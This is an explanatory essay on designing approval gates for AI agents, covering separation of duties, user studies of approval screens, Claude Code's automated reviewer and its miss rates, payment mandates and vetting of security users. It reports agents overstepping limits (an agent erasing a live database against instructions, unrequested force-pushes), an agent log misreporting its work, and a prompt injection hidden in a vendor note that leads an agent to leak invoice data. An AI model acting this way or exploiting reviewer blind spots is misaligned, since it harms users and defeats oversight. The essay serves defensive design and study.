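A provider may not know who its user is. Some attackers use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appears under those customers' names. Suspending the account may stop the attack, but it also cuts off the victim.

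The loss of privacy is considerable. Anthropic's investigators could tell that a weapons group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, and that within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Few people will object to that, but the same access would let investigators read an honest company's product plans or a patient's questions about an illness. Some business customers have arrangements that the provider will keep none of their data, and the operator of the virologists' platform used one to hide the content of requests.

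Giving this role to providers also concentrates power in a few companies, which have their own interests. Anthropic bans people for using Claude in countries it doesn't serve and for copying its models' abilities, as well as for causing harm. It banned the two toxin researchers under its rules on regions, and it says it does not claim the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. An organisation that relies on a provider's judgement should therefore ask which rules the provider enforces and whether an honest user can appeal.

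### Asking the person who would bear the harm

The person affected by a harmful action has the clearest interest in refusing it. The spies in the 2025 campaign claimed to be testing their targets' defences. A genuine test needs the target's consent, so a call to any of the roughly 30 organisations would have exposed the lie.

This works best when there are few such people and they are easy to find. An agent can wait for one patient's consent before sharing their record. But a company moving 100,000 customers to a new supplier can hardly wait for all of them to answer, and some would refuse for reasons unrelated to theft.

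Asking the person affected would sometimes defeat a legitimate purpose, as when police need to search a suspect's phone records. Many legal systems have a court decide instead, so that someone independent considers the suspect's interests without alerting the suspect. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around such restrictions. Anthropic reports that the operator asked to have the warrant requirement removed from the component that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Intelligence agents could then request a dossier without being asked for a court order.

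The platform still let a person decide whether to request each dossier, but that person worked for the service. An independent approver is a safeguard only if the principal cannot remove them from the process. Ideally, the party that enforces the gate should also control the resource it protects. For example, a phone company could refuse to release records until it receives the order directly from the court.

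### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that nobody may both request an action and approve it. Companies commonly use it for payments, where one employee enters a transfer and another releases it. A dishonest employee then needs either an accomplice or an approver who fails to notice the fraud.

To apply the rule to agents, the software has to reject approvals from the account that made the request. It also has to keep the approver's login out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can operate the approver's browser could click the approve button itself. The requester must not be able to edit the list of approvers or choose a friend from it.

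Having the software choose the approver, rather than the requester, matters most against collusion. Suppose one colleague in 50 would knowingly approve a theft. If the software picks the approver at random, a thief has a 2% chance of getting a willing one. If the thief can choose among ten colleagues and knows which of them would help, the chance rises to about 18%.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys its members about workplace frauds they have investigated. Around half of the cases involve collusion between two or more people, and the typical loss rises with the number of people. Separation of duties can still be working in spite of these figures, because if a company makes it impossible to steal alone, any thefts that remain will involve an accomplice.

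Deference may be a bigger problem, because even an honest approver can defer. Hospitals naturally separate ordering a drug from giving it, since a doctor does the first and a nurse does the second. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, by Hofling and colleagues (1966), a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label set a daily maximum of 10 milligrams, and hospital policy did not allow such orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them.

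Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, got a very different result. The nurses in their experiment knew the drug, Valium, and could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. Both experiments were small and neither involved software, but they suggest that people are more likely to resist an improper order when they understand the subject and have someone to ask. An approver who reports to the requester, doesn't know what the customer table contains and has to answer alone is in much the same position as the nurses in the first experiment.

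Using an AI model as the reviewer removes fear of the boss, but it doesn't make the review independent. In two cases, users had Claude review work to help a weapons project succeed. The weapons group in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. In a Chinese project to design a defence against torpedoes, the user had Claude write a proposal, told it to criticise its own drafts as a hostile expert, and used each round of criticism to improve the next draft.

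### The case for letting principals approve alone

Most principals are honest, and every check on them takes time. At the earlier figure of one theft in 1,000 uploads, a colleague who spends five minutes on each request will spend about 83 hours for every theft, and may still miss it. Honest employees will wait for an answer 999 times. The principal is also well placed to catch overreach, which is probably far more common than theft.

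Scrutiny by a provider burdens honest users too. The biology safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 sometimes switch harmless users to a less capable model after a biology question. Anthropic has announced changes that substantially reduce these false positives. Even when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

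These are good reasons to let people approve actions whose risks fall mainly on themselves. Someone who buys the wrong shoes through an agent loses their own money, and a second approver would only slow them down. The reasons are weaker when other people would bear the loss, because the principal then has less reason to be careful and may even gain from the harm.

A second person's approval can be worthwhile even when theft is rare. If a stolen customer table costs the company and its customers $1 million, one theft in 1,000 uploads means an average loss of $1,000 per upload. A colleague who stopped only one theft in ten would save an average of $100 per upload, far more than five minutes of their time costs. Having the colleague also approve the query that comes before the upload would waste their time if the records never leave the company without a second person's approval.

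## Setting the form and scope of an approval

Once a gate has an approver, its designer has to choose the gate's form and how much each approval covers. People may stop reading the requests if the agent asks about every step, but if one approval covers a whole goal, the agent has to work out for itself what it is allowed to do. The evidence on which form works best is recent, and nearly all of it concerns agents that overreach, not principals who mean harm.

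### Three forms of gate in one experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of every action, an automated reviewer and standing rules. In August 2026, Yan recruited people in the United States through UserTesting, a company that finds people to try out software, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The final sample had 113 people. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox, travelling to the airport and finishing trip plans.

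The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance that nobody had asked for. The three groups supervised the same actions in different ways:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer. Before the study, Yan had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge each action. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
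- 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Form of gate | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
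|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% (97 of 245) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of its necessary actions in all three groups.

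The automated reviewer never blocked anything, so the 53.9% reflects the participants' answers. It cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and those 10 covered all seven cases of overreach. If it had blocked those 10 actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

### Why standing rules blocked less

Of the 140 rules that participants in the third group wrote, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Participants therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133.

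People with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups did:

| Overreach action | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
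| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts for overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

If the people with standing rules had denied prompts as often as those who reviewed every action, their gate would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than reviewing every action did. The gate was therefore weak mainly because they denied prompts less often.

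Yan's data don't show why they approved so much. Part of the reason may be that stricter people chose "never", which left more lenient people to answer the prompts. But that can't be the whole reason, because more overreach ran in this group in total, counting actions with and without a prompt. People who have just written rules may also assume that anything that still reaches them has already passed some check.

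An "ask" rule can let through actions that a "never" rule would block, as the rules about private information show. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the assistant's tasks. But participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Before the session, participants had also answered questions about similar examples. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts that matched an example to which they had answered "never". They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a "never" rule would have enforced their earlier answers.

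Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so designers shouldn't rely on user satisfaction to judge how much a gate protects people.

The experiment has several limits. It simulated a single day with small groups and no real money or messages at stake. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Yan decided what counted as overreach, but most participants seem to have thought the call to the airport was helpful.

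Assignment to the groups was not fully random either. Yan assigned the first 100 people at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. Among the first 100 alone, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. However, only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

Yan decided in advance which standing rule covered each action in the experiment, but in a real product, software has to work out whether a tool with an obscure name deletes files or spends money. Yan tested a model on this separately, using the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

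The experiment didn't include approval of a whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. This suggests people pay more attention to plans. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't show that plan approval catches more dangerous actions.

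### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

The reviewer in Claude Code can block actions by itself, so its own mistakes matter more than those of the model in Yan's experiment. It reaches a decision in up to three steps:

1. Standing rules first let harmless actions through. The software ignores any user rule that is broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.
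2. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and answers only whether to block the latest action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally considers whether the user authorised it.

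The default list has more than 20 rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The reviewer is supposed to judge what an action does, even if the command looks harmless. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers the contents of the script.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions, because they include web pages and files in which a stranger could hide instructions. But this means the reviewer sometimes lacks useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

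In other tests by Anthropic, the reviewer was worse at judging overreach when it could read the agent's explanations and results. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Errors and mistaken consent

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
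|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step makes the product much less annoying, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 real actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach nobody noticed.

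In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but took a sign of consent to cover everything the action would do. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). This didn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

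A malicious principal can give explicit consent. Since March, Anthropic has added "hard denies", which are actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for them. They include sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and an organisation can add others. The user can still leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. An employee who wants to steal the customer table could therefore still upload it, though less conveniently. If the company also blocked both of those routes, the employee would need to find another.

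### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Deleting rows from a live database, for instance, scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

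Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

These percentages don't measure how often serious harm happens in each mode, because they leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and ten serious cases each. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

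Users also chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work, such as on a live database, may have preferred to approve each command. That would make manual sessions look worse. But the automated reviewer also did better in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which did not depend on flagged sessions. Neither result applies to malicious principals, since the comparison of sessions excluded harm that users had explicitly requested.

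The evidence supports using several forms of approval in one product. Standing rules work best when they decide a case outright, for example by forbidding a trip-planning agent from reading private messages. An automated reviewer can handle the many routine actions that remain, so that people can concentrate on the few with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

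Yan suggests narrower rules instead of asking about a whole category. If someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown could give the user a chance to cancel.

### What to write into an approval

Evidence that looks like an approval is less likely to mislead a reviewer when the approval states exactly what it covers. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, recommends that an approval cover "one exact effect" and never a goal. For example, an approval for a make-up quiz would name the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times. It would also require that nobody has yet published or attempted the quiz.

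The software calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters any detail of this request. It stores the digest with the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a single-use code. Just before the agent acts, the software checks the details and conditions again. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

Software has to enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore an instruction. The slides describe how, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, erased a live database. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but the agent still had working credentials for the database.

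For the customer table, an approval could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Upload one compressed file, identified by its digest |
| Target | The new supplier's import address, taken from the contract |
| Amount | One upload of at most 100,000 records |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval |
| Stated purpose | Migration to the new supplier, with the project number |
| Conditions | The contract is in force and the migration project is open |
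| Ask again if | The file, address or number of records changes, a condition no longer holds, or the time runs out |

The software can use the stated purpose to determine which conditions to check. An expiry time is only a rough substitute for knowing whether the purpose still applies. Suppose someone approves an upload on Monday, to be made any time until Friday, and the company cancels the contract on Wednesday. The approval would still be valid on Thursday unless the software also checked the contract or the project. If the software can't check these conditions, the approval should expire sooner.

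If an approval lapses while the approver is unavailable, the agent should wait. According to the slides, programmers should never treat an operator's absence as permission.

Narrow approvals can produce too many prompts. If the migration needs 20 batches, 20 separate requests would encourage the approver to stop reading them. One approval could instead cover up to 20 uploads to the same address, with a total limit of 100,000 records and an end date. The agent would have to ask again only if it needed another address, more records or more time.

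### A signed mandate for one purchase

Payment companies already use approvals of this kind. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a person approve a purchase before the agent finds the final offer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is continuing work on it.

AP2 calls the signed approval a mandate. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may buy something, while a closed mandate covers one transaction. If the user is present, they can approve the closed mandate directly. If they're absent, the agent turns an open mandate into a closed one on their behalf.

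AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which the user allows the agent to pay up to $200.00 to one named shop within one hour. The process works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and a separate screen shows them to the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this screen to run on ordinary software without a language model.
2. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandate. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.
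3. The agent finds an offer for $199.00, and the shop signs the details of the order. The agent then signs a closed mandate for that shop, order and amount. In the example, this happens 13 seconds after the user's approval.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the closed mandate against the limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks a linked mandate for the goods.
5. The agent receives receipts. It may not use the open mandate for another order unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed.

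A price of $201.00 would fail the check, as would a different shop or an attempt after the hour. A separate example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* limits the goods. It allows one pair of a particular gold sneaker, in one size and from one shop, also within an hour.

If a shop can't tell whether an order meets the user's conditions, it can return an error and, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*, bring the user back to approve the final order. This is useful when the original request was vague. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request that doesn't name a specific product. For repeated purchases, a mandate can set how often the agent may pay, how many times and how much in total.

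Card companies are working on something similar. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised.

AP2's documentation describes such limits as proof of the user's intent, but the payment mandate has no field for the purpose of a purchase. Its fields include the payee, amount, card, dates and fraud signals. The mandate for a GPS tracker could be identical whether the buyer wanted to track a suitcase or stalk someone.

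### Purpose as a condition of access

Database researchers have tried to make software check the purpose. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) label data with its allowed and prohibited purposes. Anyone who requests the data must declare an access purpose, which the software compares with the label. Byun and Li (2008) published a journal article on the model under the same title.

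The purposes form a tree, with general purposes above more specific ones. In the researchers' example, marketing includes direct marketing by the company and marketing by third parties. The software applies three rules:

- Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree.
- Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything above and below it.
- The software grants access if the declared purpose is allowed and not prohibited.

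If a customer allows all purposes except third-party marketing, a request for "direct marketing" succeeds, but a request for "marketing" fails because it includes third-party marketing. The label recording these permissions can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry. When each customer has their own label, the software can leave out customers who haven't allowed the declared purpose.

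A company could use the same idea to make an agent's access end with its task. It would add "supplier migration" to the customer table's allowed purposes when the project starts and remove it when the project ends. After that, the agent's query would fail even if somebody had forgotten to cancel an old approval.

The model depends on identifying the real purpose of a request, and Byun and colleagues discuss three ways to do this. Users can state the purpose themselves, which is simple but "requires complete trust on the users". The company can register a purpose for each program. The software can also infer the purpose from context, as when an employee in the shipping department uses a shipping program during business hours to look up an address.

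Registering a purpose works well for a program with one narrow function, such as a tool that can send records only to the new supplier. It works less well for programs that use data for several purposes, and a general-purpose agent is an extreme case.

*A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) develops the contextual approach. The model verifies a purpose using attributes of the user and the situation, together with the organisation's rules. This could stop an employee in shipping from claiming to do marketing, but it would not stop the employee in the customer table example, whose job does include access to the table.

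### Purpose limitation in data protection law

In the European Union, a declared purpose can also be a legal requirement. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle is called purpose limitation. They must also erase personal data that they no longer need for those purposes. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

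Organisations can find it hard to say when a purpose has ended. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, in *On Purpose and by Necessity*, propose treating each business process as a purpose. An online shop, for example, would have separate processes for registering customers, fulfilling orders and sending advertisements. Each process specifies the data it collects and uses, and has an end.

A numbered migration project is a useful entry for the purpose field in an approval because it has an owner and a closing date, unlike "business need," which could describe almost anything and might never end. When the owner closes the project, the software can cancel any approval that refers to it.

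Cancelling an approval doesn't remove data the agent has already copied, so the approval should also specify when the agent must delete its copies, especially any on a file-sharing service.

Basin and colleagues also show why examining a program's code can't establish its purpose. An employee of an online shop could use the same messaging program to warn every customer about a delivery strike, advertise a product or ask for votes in an election. The researchers suggest that a manager approve the text of such messages. This works because the text reveals misuse that the contents of the customer table wouldn't.

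### When the stated purpose is false

If an employee stealing the customer table gives "supplier migration" as the purpose and adds the real project number, the database will release the records because migration is an allowed purpose. The approval will look specific and legitimate, and it will expire on time.

AP2 lets developers create new kinds of limits for mandates, so they could add a purpose field there too. But each new limit needs a check that software can run. Software could compare a declared purpose with a list of permitted ones, but this wouldn't show that the declaration was true.

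Requiring a declaration still has some value because it commits the employee to a specific claim that someone else can compare with a contract or a project plan. If the theft is discovered, the company will also have a record of the lie.

A fixed target address protects the company more directly, as long as it comes from the contract and not the employee. If the employee supplies both the purpose and the address, the approval only ensures that the agent does what the employee described.

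## Giving the approver evidence of purpose

Approvers usually judge an agent by its own account, because the model that proposes a plan also tends to write the reasons for it and the summary on the approval screen. If the employee in the customer table example asks for an upload "for the supplier migration", the agent will probably repeat that phrase in its summary. The approver therefore needs evidence that neither the employee nor the agent wrote.

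### How people judge an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. It wrote a plan for each task, three of them correct and three flawed, and then carried out the steps. The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant as it worked. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

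On the flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people gave an answer that matched the plan's quality, depending on the task and the group. The two groups that couldn't edit give the clearest comparison, because everyone in them judged the same plans. People in these groups trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones (79% to 97%, compared with 81% to 97%).

Editing helped with one of the flawed plans, which put two currency transactions into a single step although the assistant could perform only one action per step. The assistant never completed this task when people had to accept the plan as written, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could edit it. But editing also slightly lowered the average quality of the three correct plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

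Professionals take a similar shortcut. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Five of the 17 treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent does, a finding that Mitchell and colleagues later repeated. These developers checked the plan because reading all the code took too long. Another developer compared an agent's work with its stated reasons and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said".

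However, agents don't always follow their plans. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers reviewed plans for new software features, and agents then carried out the accepted plans without supervision. Developers using the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex added 18 requirements that the researchers could trace into the finished work, and the agents met 11 of them. One agent built only the server side of a feature, without the planned web and mobile changes, but its work passed every test the researchers had written for that feature.

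Felder and colleagues were mainly testing Waypoint, a review tool that marks the evidence behind each of the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts of a plan. Each developer reviewed one plan with it and one without. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan they reviewed with Waypoint, and 15 of the 16 said the tool helped them better understand what the agent would do. But their scores on a short comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. With 16 people and three questions per quiz, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

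*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a web-browsing agent. In the first of its three studies, each with 12 people, one participant asked for extra items with a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

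In the last study, a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, but a plan for theft can look just as reasonable.

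Effort alone doesn't solve this either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected their agents' output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. Designers therefore have to work out which fact could prove a request wrong and show it to the approver.

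### What better evidence can do

An experiment on approval screens suggests that giving the approver evidence of purpose works, at least against an agent that strays. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, but the problem is where the file's contents came from.

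Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 such requests, half of them harmful. They used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
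| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do overall | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The advantage of the overall statement over the plain log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the violation depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. In ordinary work, harmful requests would be far rarer than one in two, and approvers would probably be less alert.

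The facts on the best screen are designed to come from a monitor that records what the agent does and which files it uses to make others. The monitor does not use the agent's own account, much as Anthropic's automated reviewer does not. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations.

The participants could recognise a violation because the screen showed the user's own restriction, "summary totals only". An employee who wants to steal the customer table won't write a restriction that forbids it, so the restriction, like the upload address, should come from the supplier's contract. The approver might then see that the file contains 100,000 customers while the contract covers 60,000.

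### Five questions about purpose

An approver can also question the principal directly. "Is this for a legitimate purpose?" is useless, because a thief and an honest employee will both say yes. For the customer table, five questions ask for something the approver can check:

| Question | Answer in an honest migration | Evidence that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result? | The new supplier | The supplier isn't expecting a file |
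| Who owns the destination? | The supplier | The account belongs to a private person |
| Which steps does the stated purpose not need? | None | The supplier's import guide asks for less data than the file contains |
| Who would object if told? | Nobody who knows about the project | The sales director has never heard of the migration |
| What will be done with the output? | The supplier will import it, and the team will delete its copy | The supplier's system shows no import by the agreed date |

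If the agent uploads the table to a file-sharing service, whoever controls the folder decides who can open it, and that person may not be the intended recipient. A thief can name a folder after the supplier, so the approver should check which account owns it. The approver should also take the supplier's telephone number from the contract, because a number in the request could belong to an accomplice.

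To find unnecessary steps, the approver can consider whether the plan would still serve its purpose without each one, which is how Tschantz and colleagues define a redundant step. The same test applies to data. A migration needs customers' names and orders, but it may not need the sales team's private notes on which customers are unhappy, which would be valuable to a competitor. Including unnecessary data is weak evidence of theft, since exporting a whole table is easier than choosing columns and honest people often do it. The approver can have the agent remove the notes, which keeps some of the most valuable data from a thief with little loss to an honest employee.

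To answer the question about objections, the approver has to consider the people the request affects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that these people may never have delegated anything to an agent, and argues that they need their own ways to receive notice, object and seek a remedy. For the customer table, the approver could notify the sales director and whoever is responsible for data protection before the upload. If the employee asks the approver not to tell them, the approver has reason to stop and find out why. Secrecy can be legitimate, for example if the company has not told its current supplier that it is leaving, so the approver should ask who inside the company already knows.

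The last question is about the future, so the approver often can't check the answer yet. But they can get the employee to commit to a date, a number of records and a contact at the supplier, and check these after the upload.

The employee should answer all five questions personally. An agent given only the words "supplier migration" could write a fluent reply to each one, and the approver would again be reading plausible text with no evidence behind it.

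### Vetting people before they ask

Questions work well when the approver can check the answers against a contract, but a model provider usually has no such document. A user who asks for a program that breaks into a server may be testing their own company's defences or attacking somebody else's. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both ran programmes that vetted people in advance and then relaxed some model restrictions for security work.

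OpenAI's Daybreak programme was previously called Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue covers mostly defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red covers advanced security tests and gives access to specialised models. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. It weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security more broadly.

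Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they go through a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, the kind of identity check banks use. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key that nobody can copy. The key makes it much harder for an attacker to take over an approved account.

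Anthropic has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes what each one requires:

- Defense Access, for defensive work, is open to individuals and organisations. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
- Red Team Access, for work such as writing attack tools and breaking into systems with permission, is open only to organisations. A testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without these can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from recent work.
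- Specialized Access, for tests of critical systems such as power grids, is also open only to organisations. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is the right approach, because a dishonest applicant can write their own profile but would have to deceive or corrupt somebody else to get into the register.

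Both programmes still rely a good deal on applicants' own statements. Organisations attest to Anthropic that they have certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks on staff. Companies and governments that test their own systems confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's users promise to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

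These declarations concern the fact that separates a security test from an attack. The spies who used Claude in 2025 claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Requiring a registration number and an accreditation would have tested that claim, but a real, accredited firm can also attack a company that never hired it.

The companies' guidance pages don't report how many applicants pass or how many approved users later cause harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they supplement its other safeguards. OpenAI has also disclosed a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

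### What a pass or a failure is worth

Even without published results, a simple calculation shows what to expect from an imperfect check. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is dishonest, and that 90% of honest applicants and 30% of dishonest ones pass. Among 100,000 applicants, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 honest applicants | 89,910 | 9,990 |
| 100 dishonest applicants | 30 | 70 |

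An applicant who passes has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being dishonest, while one who fails has about a 1 in 144 chance. Passing divides the odds of dishonesty by three, and failing multiplies them by seven.

The check stops 70 of the 100 dishonest applicants, which is valuable if each of them could do great damage. But it also turns away about 143 honest people for every dishonest one, so anyone who fails should have a chance to send better evidence.

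Attackers may be much more common than 1 in 1,000 among people who want help breaking into systems. If 1 in 20 applicants were dishonest, the chance that an applicant was dishonest would be about 1 in 58 after passing the same check and 27% after failing it. The provider would then have good reason to keep watching even the people it had approved.

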